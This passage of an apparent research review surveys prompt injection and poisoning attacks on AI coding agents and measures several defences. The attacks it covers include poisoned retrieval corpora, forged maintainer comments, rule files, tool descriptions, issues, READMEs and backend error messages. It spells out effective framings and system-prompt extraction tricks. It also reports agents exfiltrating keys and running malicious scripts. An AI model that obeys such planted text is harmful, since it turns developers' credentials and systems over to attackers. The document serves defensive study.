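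Plausible advice was far more effective than text optimized to bypass a model's safety training. In a test with GPT-4o mini and matplotlib, the researchers replaced the recommendation with such text, which looks like gibberish, and kept the string that improves ranking. About seven of the top ten segments were still poisoned, but the success rate fell from 67.7% to 8.1%. Even a single plain recommendation with no ranking string succeeded 19.4% of the time.

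False package advice can also come from sources other than a search corpus. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid malicious code in the examples and configuration templates of skills, which agents then reused in normal tasks. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious skills that steer an agent's choice of dependencies. A harness loads skills as guidance, so malicious skills start with more trust than search results do. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) uses ordinary setup documentation that names lookalike packages. This differs from hiding a command in a repository because the developer asked the agent to install the listed packages.

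### Code examples with a security flaw

A poisoned example can also spread a weakness without introducing a new package. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 12,053 functions from real projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The clean corpus contained only the repaired versions. The researchers then added the vulnerable functions that best matched each request. A language model judged whether the generated code was vulnerable. The table shows the results when an embedding-based search gave the code-generating model one example.

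| Model | Vulnerable code, clean corpus | One poisoned example added | Nine added | Similarity to the correct code, clean corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 0.60 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 0.76 |

One poisoned example raised the share of vulnerable code from 29% to 48%, an increase of 19 points, though the paper's headline attributes the full 48% to the example. The example was one of 12,054 entries (0.008%), but the search selected it for 38% of requests. If the other requests were unaffected, the example raised the chance of vulnerable code by roughly 40 to 50 points when it reached the prompt.

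Some of the measured increase may be error. When a keyword search selected the examples, the nine poisoned ones reached only 7% of requests, so they could have raised Llama 3's rate of vulnerable code by at most 7 points. The measured rate rose by 11, from 22% to 33%. The judge model is a likely source of that error, because it matched manual inspection only 77% to 81% of the time.

This attacker knew the requests in advance. When the researchers instead targeted common kinds of function without seeing the requests, they had to add vulnerable code equal to 20% of the corpus to raise CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36%.

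Gadey and colleagues assumed an attacker can guess common tasks, such as downloading a log file, but knows nothing about the victim's system. They took repaired functions, removed the protection, and described the code as safe in a comment. In the log file example, the original function checks that the requested file is in the log folder, while the poisoned version only trims spaces from the file name. They added 85 of these poisoned functions, one per task, to the 12,053 entries, making up 0.7% of the corpus.

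All 85 poisoned functions reached the prompt for their matching request, even after the researchers reworded the requests. The generated code contained the intended weakness in 80% of cases with Qwen 3.5 9B, 93% with Code Llama 13B and 80% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. When the researchers replaced the poisoned functions with the safe originals, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29%). When the prompt also contained security guidance, the attack succeeded in 40% to 71% of cases.

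The false safety comment made almost no difference. The attack on Code Llama succeeded 79 times out of 85 with the comment and 77 times without it, so the model was mainly copying code. A filter that looks for persuasive or imperative sentences would find nothing to remove in the version without the comment. The exact rates depend on the judge here too. A second judge model found the weakness in 100% of the Qwen outputs, while the first found it in 80%.

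The example doesn't have to be vulnerable. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) describes an attack that inserts a computed string into a correct example, so that a model using it as a reference writes a slightly different, vulnerable version. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack that poisons a corpus to increase the model's energy use by making its output longer.

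The effect of these attacks on functional correctness is largely unknown, because the three experiments with reported rates did not run the generated programs against functional tests. Lin, Chen and colleagues found that similarity to the correct code barely changed, but a missing safety check is a small edit, and similar code can still be broken. Ye, Su and Qian found no significant difference in security warnings, code quality scores or style errors between a poisoned and a clean corpus for three Python libraries. Code that imports a fake package works only if the attacker's package reproduces the functions of the real one.

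### Data disguised as trusted metadata

A developer might tell an agent to accept advice only from a project's maintainers. This assumes that the agent can tell who wrote each text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attack this assumption. They divide what an agent reads into trusted data T, such as an author's name supplied by GitHub, and untrusted data U, such as the text of a comment. Let I be the instructions, A the attacker's text and M the model. In both kinds of attack, A is inside U, but the model behaves as if it were somewhere else:

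Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In one demonstration, a developer asks an agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. An attacker has posted a comment containing text that imitates the start of a second comment, attributed to a maintainer. The model reads the one comment as two and runs the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix. In another demonstration, a pull request's description imitates the record of a code review tool returning a harmless change. The agent treats the code as already reviewed and merges the real, malicious change. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default, the agents asked the user for permission first, but they explained the action with the same false account.

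The trick resembles a forged role marker, but it imitates the boundaries between records inside a tool result. Escaping the attacker's quotation marks doesn't solve the problem, because a language model may still read an escaped quotation mark as the end of a field, even though a conventional parser treats it as ordinary text. Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, forged entries in JSON data produced the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. With GPT-5.2, the attack worked almost as often (38.8%) when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

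Choi and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo. Ordinary instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, and data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. The comparison is not exact, because the 935 instruction injections came from the existing benchmark and the researchers designed the 108 data injections themselves. Even so, the agent's resistance to injected commands clearly did not carry over to false data. The paper gives no success rates for the demonstrations on coding agents.

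### Following true and false documentation

If a model cannot tell whether a documentation page is true, training it to follow documentation more closely should also make it follow false pages more often. One way to test this is to measure the share of true pages (T) and the share of false pages (F) that each model follows. Models with a higher T should also have a higher F. The difference T − F measures how well a model distinguishes true pages from false ones.

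For a function created after a model's training, the model has no basis for accepting a true documentation page and rejecting a false one if both are equally plausible given its training data and the rest of its prompt. For older functions, a model could use what it learned in training to reject a false page, but this could also lead it to reject a genuine update.

The results of Lin, Chen and colleagues allow an indirect test, which they do not discuss, of whether models that copy retrieved code more closely are also more affected by poisoned examples. Their clean corpus apparently contained the correct version of every requested function. Similarity to the correct code was about 0.75 for three of the models with embedding-based search, but only 0.17 to 0.24 with keyword search, so the high scores probably come from copying the retrieved answer. Llama 3 copied correct code least closely,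 and it also had the smallest increase in vulnerable code after nine poisoned examples (19 points, against 21 to 25 for the others). This fits the expected pattern, but the other three models are nearly tied on similarity, so the evidence comes mostly from one model. Llama 3 is also the smallest of the open models, and a weaker model may copy both good and bad examples less accurately.

Choi and colleagues tested the same six models on genuine and forged data. On simplified web pages, all six answered 98% to 100% of the harmless questions correctly, but forged entries succeeded at rates from 33.3% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to 100% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini). Models that use genuine data about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how easily forged data misleads them. This is only partial evidence against the inference, because the forged entries imitated the page's structure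 and may have contained clues that a well-written false page would not.

None of these studies tested several models on true and false versions of the same documentation page. Gadey and colleagues gave Code Llama both safe and poisoned examples for the same tasks, but they did not repeat this with the other two models or test Code Llama without any example. GPT-4o mini adopted documented API changes most often in the experiment by Ashik and colleagues, and it was also the model most susceptible to the fake matplotlib package. However, it is the only model in both experiments, so the two results cannot be compared across models. A proper test would give each model the same task with a true page, a false page and no page, using functions both familiar and unfamiliar to the model.

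Ashik and colleagues recommend that coding tools automatically insert current documentation whenever a task involves a library. This would help with models' outdated knowledge, but it would also let anyone who can alter that documentation inject content into the prompt for every such task.

### Telling true documentation from false

The harness can exclude pages from unknown sources by checking their provenance, the record of where a text came from. It has to keep this record itself, because an attacker can forge a source named inside the text. One way to do this is to add a random suffix to the field names in tool results, so that an attacker cannot imitate them. Another is to track which data comes from untrusted sources and restrict how the agent may use it. The table shows how three defenses affected data injection against GPT-5.2 in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

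| Defense | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Policies that restrict tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of data flow | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. A less restrictive approach would limit each source to its own subject. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which cites agent data injection as a related attack, suggests tying feedback from a software component to what its owner is authorized to control. If the same rule applied to documentation, a library's page could explain how to call the library but could not by itself justify installing an unrelated package. The suggestion is untested, and it would not stop an attacker who changes the library's official page to recommend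 an unsafe setting.

Cross-checking a page against others only helps if the pages are independent. In the matplotlib attack, about seven of the ten retrieved segments were poisoned, so a majority vote among them would have favored the fake package. Cross-checking can also reject true information, because older pages will outnumber the first correct description of a new change.

Before installing a package, a harness can check its name against the project's existing dependencies or a list of approved packages. The name's presence in the public registry is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can register it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that no coding agent runs the available package-checking tools before installing Python packages, and proposes an automatic check at that point. Ye, Su and Qian warn that strict lists of approved packages could entrench the few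 libraries that models already favor. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to complete an import of a machine learning package 100 times, it chose scikit-learn every time. Package checks also don't catch unsafe calls to legitimate libraries.

Running the code can expose a nonexistent function or a misnamed argument. But a malicious package may cause damage during installation, so the test must run in an isolated environment without the developer's credentials. Security flaws are harder to find this way because the code does what the developer asked. The poisoned function for downloading log files would return the right log in a normal test. Only a test that tried to download a file outside the log folder would reveal the missing check.

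## Prompt injection measured on coding assistants

A coding assistant usually has a command shell with the developer's permissions, so a successful injection can copy credentials or delete files. Several teams have measured how often injections succeed by planting instructions in the material that coding assistants read. The message role given to that material depends on how it arrives and on the harness.

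| Route | Usual role on arrival | Who could plant the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file or project instruction file | User message in Codex and Claude Code | Project contributors, or strangers who share rule files online |
| Tool description | Developer message in harmony | Operator of the tool |
| Skill description | System message in Claude Code | Author of the skill |
| Issue or pull request | User message if the developer pastes it, tool output if the agent fetches it | Often anyone with an account |
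| README or source comment | Tool output | Contributors to the project or to a library |
| Error message or test result | Tool output | Whoever controls the service or the test |

### Rule files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned rule files on two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They took five rule files from a popular public collection, matched each with an open-source project, and added one malicious instruction at a time. Their test set, AIShellJack, has 314 such instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They replaced words like "steal" with neutral technical language. They set both editors to run commands without asking for approval. In each run, they asked the editor to refactor the project according to the rule file and logged every command it ran.

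In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor chooses the model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The researchers tested specific models on one of them, a TypeScript project.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% |

The paper's text gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but the table of outcomes gives 73.9%. Either way, the same model with the same instructions was much more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot. The researchers ran each test only once, but with 314 instructions, chance is an unlikely explanation. The two editors differ in their system prompts, their tools and possibly the role they give a rule file. The researchers did not record the assembled requests, so the data cannot show which of these differences mattered.

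A program compared the commands that the editor ran with the expected command. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if any one part matched that was not routine setup. Despite this low threshold, the program's classifications were 99.1% accurate when two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole action. Counting only those would lower a success rate of 84% to about 75%.

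The rates also depend on the attacker's goal. The table shows averages over the five projects in Cursor's Auto mode. Some instructions count toward more than one goal.

| Goal | Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the system | 56 | 91.1% |
| Disrupt or damage it | 20 | 83.0% |
| Collect data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Gain higher privileges | 38 | 71.5% |
| Obtain credentials | 39 | 68.2% |
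| Evade defenses | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Exploring a system often takes one command that developers also use, while sending data out may take several. The order of the goals may therefore reflect difficulty as much as caution.

Wording had a larger effect than any of these factors. The standard injection put the instruction under a heading that made it compulsory and added that it was for debugging. Using 20 data-collection instructions in Auto mode, the researchers varied this frame:

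| Frame around the instruction | Successful attacks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory heading and debugging reason | 15 |
| Compulsory heading only | 17 |
| Debugging reason only | 0 |
| Almost no frame | 1 |
| Standard frame, elsewhere in the file | 19 |

The success rate ranged from 0% to 95% even though the file and its route to the model stayed the same. The high rates in the main test therefore depend on one Markdown heading as well as on the authority of rule files. Rewording the developer's request made little difference (15 to 19 successes), even when the request did not mention the rule file.

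In another variant, the injection told the editor to write the command into one of the project's source files and run that file. In 277 of 314 runs (88.2%), the resulting code contained the malicious operation. A developer who reviews every terminal command could still miss it, because running the project's own program looks routine.

These tests used software from mid-2025. A follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repeats the results and adds vulnerabilities that others found in real products. For example, Cursor 1.7 and earlier loaded a project's rule files automatically, which could lead to remote command execution with permissive settings. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a persistent injection in Codex through an AGENTS.md file that an attacker could change. OpenAI responded by hardening its repository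 workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as untrusted input, although Codex normally delivers the file in the user role.

### Tool descriptions and tool results

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumed that a developer had connected the coding agent to a malicious tool. The developer then asked for a maze game, which was unrelated to the tool. According to the tool's description, the agent had to call the tool first, and the tool's result contained an instruction to run a command that would download and execute a script. An attempt succeeded if the agent called its shell with that command. The researchers made up to ten attempts for each combination of agent and model, and later repeated the test with newer versions of five of the six agents.

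| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, older agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, newer agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, newer agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not available |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack became much less effective against Claude Code and Cursor after the agents were updated, with the model fixed at Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the two agents assemble the prompt. Both agents now list only tool names, so the false description no longer reaches the model and nothing prompts it to call the tool for a maze game. Windsurf and Cline had no comparable redesign and remained vulnerable. The new releases contain other changes too, but this is good evidence that prompt assembly affects how well injection works. The protection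 may be weaker when a task needs the tool, because the model would then call it and read its result.

The results also depended on the model. Attack success in Windsurf and Cline fell from 100% to 0% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was also 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in every agent tested. Xie and colleagues call separating tool descriptions the decisive defense and consider the model's training insufficient. That fits the results for Gemini but not those for the two newer Claude models, which resisted the attack even with the full description in the prompt. Ten attempts is also a small sample, since an attack with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

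The researchers also tested putting the content of both the tool's description and its result into the description alone. This never worked against the older version of Cursor with GPT-5, while the attack that used both succeeded in 90% of attempts. Moving instructions out of the description should not help if only authority matters, since tool output ranks lowest. But the comparison changes timing and wording as well as role, because the result arrives after the model has started the supposed setup and repeats part of the description.

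A system prompt rule restricting commands from external sources may have made GPT-5 less likely to run the injected command. Xie and colleagues found such a rule in Cline and Trae but not in Cursor. GPT-5 ran the command in 90% of attempts in the older version of Cursor, but in only 20% in the older versions of Cline and Trae. However, the other models tested in Cline and Trae ran it in 80% to 100% of attempts despite the rule.

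To read these hidden prompts, the researchers used a tool with a required argument labeled as the system prompt. Many models filled it in, even though the attack contained no instruction to reveal secrets. This method recovered the most text in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model, including some where direct requests recovered nothing.

Claude Code also had a second model that checked commands. In one demonstration, this model saw only the command and correctly flagged it as an injection. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had read the tool's false explanation. It dismissed the warning as a false alarm and ran the command, which the second model could not block.

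### Skills and issues

Liu and colleagues cite the security company Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills from public registries. It found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, and 91% of the confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with ordinary malware. These figures indicate how often a developer might come across a dangerous skill, but they don't measure how often an assistant would obey one.

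Issues are harder to treat as data because when a developer asks an agent to resolve a bug report, the report is the task, even if a stranger wrote it. Singh, Yang and Chen tested coding agents on malicious issues in IssueTrojanBench, published in July 2026. According to *IssueTrojanBench*, a blog post about the benchmark (Vaughan, 2026), they wrote 696 malicious variants of six issues from two Python projects and ran them on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The malicious instructions got past every safeguard in 66.5% of runs overall and 79.2% on Codex Desktop. Every attack that failed did so because the model refused, not because the agent's own safeguards stopped it.

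The 4,176 runs (six per variant) that Vaughan (2026) reports in an earlier post all derive from the same six issues, so the sample is narrower than the total suggests. He also notes that the benchmark did not include Codex's command-line version, which has a different security design. The result for Codex Desktop therefore does not carry over to all of Codex. It also does not show that OpenAI's template is weaker than Anthropic's, because the models differed too.

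The benchmark also covers issues that carry their instructions through comments, PDFs, websites, source files and image metadata, as listed in Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. An agent that opens an attached PDF would normally receive the PDF's text as tool output, although the issue itself may have arrived in the user's message.

*CodeIPI*, an Inspect Evals benchmark, places injections in issues, code comments and README files, and pairs each one with a real bug to fix. It scores resistance, task completion and detection separately.

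### A README that recommended a harmful script

In July 2026, Khlaaf and Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack in which they asked Claude Code and Codex to perform security testing on a modified copy of an open-source Python library. They had added a script that started a malicious program, as well as other files that made the program look legitimate. The README presented the script as the project's usual security check, but the documentation never openly ordered the agent to do anything.

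The researchers designed the attack for Claude Code, where it worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also worked without changes on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents inspected the files, judged the script safe and ran it without asking the user. They were in modes where a classifier approves commands it considers safe and refers only risky ones to the user.

Treating the README as information would not have prevented the attack, because running a project's own security check is a sensible way to carry out the user's request. The agents tried to verify the script and failed, so they did not blindly obey the file. In this respect, the case is closer to false documentation than to a command that poses as the user's. By contrast, the institute reports that when the maintainer of a Java testing library planted an open instruction to delete tests and code, Claude Code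 detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about the findings, although they fall outside the companies' disclosure policies. The article includes no reply from either company.

The AI Now Institute concludes that better models cannot fix the problem and advises against using such agents for cyber defense at all. A working demonstration proves that these versions were vulnerable, but not how often the attack would succeed or whether a later model could resist it. Mahammadli, a security specialist quoted in the magazine, agrees that training cannot remove the weakness but rejects the broader conclusion. He blames setups that give one process untrusted data, a command shell and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier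 as protection.

### Error messages from another team's software

Fu and colleagues studied text that a program returns while the agent is working. In their experiment, CARI, the agent has to repair a failing test in a small to-do application. An attacker has compromised the application's backend, which another team controls. When the agent sends a certain request, the backend returns an error message with malicious advice on how to fix the problem.

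The researchers tested ten goals on five models, with the application written in four programming languages and 15 trials per combination. All models ran in mini-swe-agent, a small research harness. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). Success required a completed action, such as a fake credential reaching the attacker's test server. Printing a command did not count. The attack worked least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%). The programming language made almost no difference.

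They then ran two of the models in commercial agents, using only the Python version. Both agents could execute commands without human approval in this setup. The table shows six of the ten goals.

| Goal | GPT-5.4-mini, research harness | GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.5, research harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an untrusted package | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
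| Delete the agent's history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Send out a private SSH key | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Keep retrying a failed test | 53.3% | 46.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Loosen a file's permissions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Add the attacker's login key | 40.0% | 0% | 93.3% | 0% |
| All ten goals | 84.7% | 61.3% | 98.0% | 58.7% |

Two attack goals that often succeeded in the research harness never succeeded against the commercial agents, but much of this resistance depended on wording. When the researchers replaced explicit commands and file paths with general repair language, Codex loosened the permissions in 46.7% of trials and Claude Code in 40.0%. Success rates for the login key goal rose from 0% to 33.3% and 40.0%, respectively. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models often recognize familiar attacks instead of identifying where a text came from.

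Retry loops can waste many tokens even if nothing is stolen. In successful attacks, the agents obeyed an instruction to repeat a test 100 times and used, on average, about 2,000 times as many tokens as on the normal task. One model accounts for much of that average, and the median increase was 783-fold. A step limit would have ended the loop earlier, but the harness had none.

An injection can also spread from another team's error message into the victim's own repository. In a further test with three models, the error message contained an instruction to write a similar instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran that file, followed the instruction and created another such file, and this continued through all five agents in the chain.

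Another experiment by Fu and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of context. They put the same malicious text in three places and told the agent to look there, so that the text always entered the prompt. Each percentage is based on 45 trials.

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
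| Reply to the agent's own failed request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The researchers describe no change in message role, and an agent would ordinarily read all three as tool output. If so, the role cannot explain a difference of more than 80 points. The text probably seemed more relevant when it came in response to a request that had just failed. Repetition may also account for some of the difference, because the backend, unlike a document, could repeat the text each time the agent retried.

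### Which rates can be compared

Attacks with the same label can differ between studies. AIShellJack and CARI both include an attack on the file that lists which SSH keys may log in to a computer. In AIShellJack, the instruction was to overwrite the file with its existing contents, and four of the five editor and model combinations did so. In CARI, the instruction was to add the attacker's key, and Codex and Claude Code never did so with the original wording. Adding a key is plainly more suspicious, so these results do not show that AIShellJack's rule files are more dangerous than CARI's error messages.

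Permissions and model versions also differ. Liu and colleagues removed every approval step, while the AI Now Institute left approval to a classifier. A rate of 84% from 2025 and one of 61% from 2026 therefore cannot be used to rank the assistants or their templates. Comparing one model in two harnesses is more informative, but the system prompt, tools and safeguards still change along with the template.

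To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to move the same injected text between roles while keeping the model, task, harness and permissions fixed. None of the experiments on coding assistants reported here did this. Fisher's small test of Claude Opus 5 did, but its task was a weather report, not code.

Two benchmarks vary the type of file that carries the injection. *RepoGuardBench* places injections in README files, issues, code comments, test logs and rule files, with 2,340 runs on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. *Trojan Horse* (2026) hides malicious content in copies of real projects, gives the agent an ordinary task that does not mention it, and records which type of file carries it. But changing the file type does not necessarily change the message role, since a README and a test log can both reach the model as tool output.

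With an open-source harness, researchers could run the missing test fairly easily by delivering the same README sentence as tool output, in a user message and in a developer message, and checking the assembled request each time. Testing the chat template itself is harder, because unfamiliar markers could lower the attack success rate just by making the agent worse at following any instruction.

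## Defences built into the template and into training

Harness developers can defend against injected instructions by changing the surrounding text, and model developers can change how the model processes that text. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that only add words to the prompt.

| Defense | What changes in the input | What the model must learn | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
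| Delimiters and reminders | Extra text around or after the outside text | Nothing new | Outside text can imitate the delimiter, and the model may ignore the reminder |
| Marking or encoding the outside text | The outside text itself, throughout | To read the altered text and give it less authority | Exact code becomes harder to read and copy |
| Removing or escaping role markers | Forged markers disappear or become ordinary tokens | Nothing | Plain injections and imitation markers still work |
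| A reserved role for data | New role markers around the outside text | To ignore instructions under that role | Adaptive attacks, and data with instructions that the model should follow |
| Role information in the embeddings | The numbers that represent each token, but not the tokens | To interpret the altered numbers | Requires access to the model, and tests cover only small ones |

### Delimiters, reminders and spotlighting

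In the timeout example, the harness could put a delimiter before and after the documentation page and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. This defence can be used with any model, but it depends on the model following that instruction rather than the ones in the page.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) used a strong version of this defence as a baseline in *ASIDE*. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to use reserved delimiters and a prompt that identified the instructions and the data. Injections still succeeded in 15.3% of attempts on the code part of BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, and in about 45% on two other test sets. They did not run these tests without delimiters, so the results don't show how much the delimiters helped. In the ChatInject experiments, boundary marks and repeated requests were also not enough to stop injections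 that used forged role markers.

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, can alter the whole outside text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists its three forms as delimiters, datamarking and encoding. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, typically in place of spaces. Encoding converts the text into a format such as Base64, which the model has to decode. An attacker who forges a closing delimiter gains little against datamarking or encoding, because the harness alters the forged delimiter too.

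Both forms suit prose better than code. Python uses spaces to mark which lines belong together, so a model would have to restore the exact indentation of a datamarked example before reusing it. Base64 makes text about a third longer and hides the word fragments the tokenizer normally recognizes. A model that misreads one character of a function's name will write a program that doesn't run.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares defenses for coding agents, including spotlighting. With spotlighting, the agents refused 13.8% of requests to run something harmful, compared with 11.5% without a defense. But these requests came from the user, so there was no outside text for spotlighting to mark. The result is therefore little evidence of how well spotlighting stops injections.

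### Security rules in a coding agent's system prompt

SkillShield, which Wu and colleagues proposed in August 2026, works like a specific reminder. A language model reads a collection of known attacks and writes a document of up to 10,000 characters. The document lists warning signs, such as particular commands and file paths, and includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests entirely. The harness keeps the document in the system prompt for the whole session. The document alone can be slightly longer than the entire system prompt captured from Claude Code.

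The researchers tested six models in a small research harness on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful tasks for coding agents.

| Security rules in the system prompt | Harmful tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| One document for all kinds of attack | 43.6% |
| One document for a group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| One document for the exact kind of attack | 14.5% |

The last figure is an upper bound on what the method can do, because a developer rarely knows which attack to expect. Broader documents are less effective partly because the model that writes them leaves out details. When the researchers pasted together the specific documents for a group and cut the result to the same length, the rate for groups fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

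Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the rules. They also make no claim about instructions planted in project files, because RedCode doesn't separate those from the user's requests. The document opens with an order to refuse harmful *user* requests, and a model might not apply this to instructions in a README.

How much the rules hinder ordinary work is uncertain. Given descriptions of 731 harmless programming tasks, the models refused only 0.14% on safety grounds, but they replied just once to each description and did not carry out the tasks. An agent could accept a task and later refuse to delete an old build folder because the rules list the deletion command as a warning sign.

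With one version of the broad document, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.1% of harmful requests, but 92.5% of its attempts to carry them out failed. The document may have made the model worse at running commands in general. Only a test of whether agents still complete ordinary tasks could rule this out.

### Removing and escaping role markers

Deleting or escaping text that looks like a role marker can damage legitimate code. Tokenizing outside text separately from the template's markers avoids this, since the model still receives every character of that text.

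*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server already escapes markers correctly, but points out that imitation markers can still mislead the model when they arrive as ordinary tokens. Escaping also has no effect on an injection without markers, so the model itself has to learn to ignore instructions in outside text.

### A separate role for data

*StruQ* introduced a special message type for outside text and trained the model to ignore instructions in it. *SecAlign* (2024) kept this structure but trained the model on pairs of good and bad replies. Maloyan and Namiot report that attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ, and that SecAlign reduced the success rate from 96% to 2%.

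Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, calls the new role "input". In the timeout example, the request would stay under the user role and the documentation page would go under the input role. To make a training example, the researchers take a request and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They insert an unrelated question into the data, for instance about the origins of yoga. The good reply, y⁺, is what the original model writes when the data is clean, and the bad reply, y⁻, is its answer to the question about yoga. Training then minimizes

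L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here x is the input with the injection, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more probable relative to the bad one than it was in the original model.

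When the researchers applied the older SecAlign method to Llama 3.3 70B, it stopped every attack on AgentDojo but left the model almost useless.

| AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |

SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore the last instruction in the prompt, whatever its role. A model trained this way returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also takes its good and bad example replies from the model being trained, whereas SecAlign took them from an older model. Leaving out either change lowered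 the share of completed tasks to 15.5%.

Before Meta-SecAlign training, the Llama model often failed to produce a working tool call. The training fixed this, but the researchers don't know why. Three other models completed one to two percentage points fewer tasks after the training, so it does not generally make agents better at their tasks.

Another of their tests is relevant to code, where ordinary text often contains commands. The researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model to reword imperative sentences without carrying them out, and it did so correctly 19.8% of the time before the training and 78.9% after. The model evidently became better at handling commands as text, but the test does not show whether it would still follow a README's build steps when it should.

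### Training against attackers who adapt

The attacks on AgentDojo were fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the injection in response to the defended model's replies, usually over many attempts. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of test on Qwen3.6-27B using SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated instruction in the data for a text task. They also ran AgentDojo with fixed attacks.

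| Training method | SEP, fixed attacks | SEP, adaptive attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

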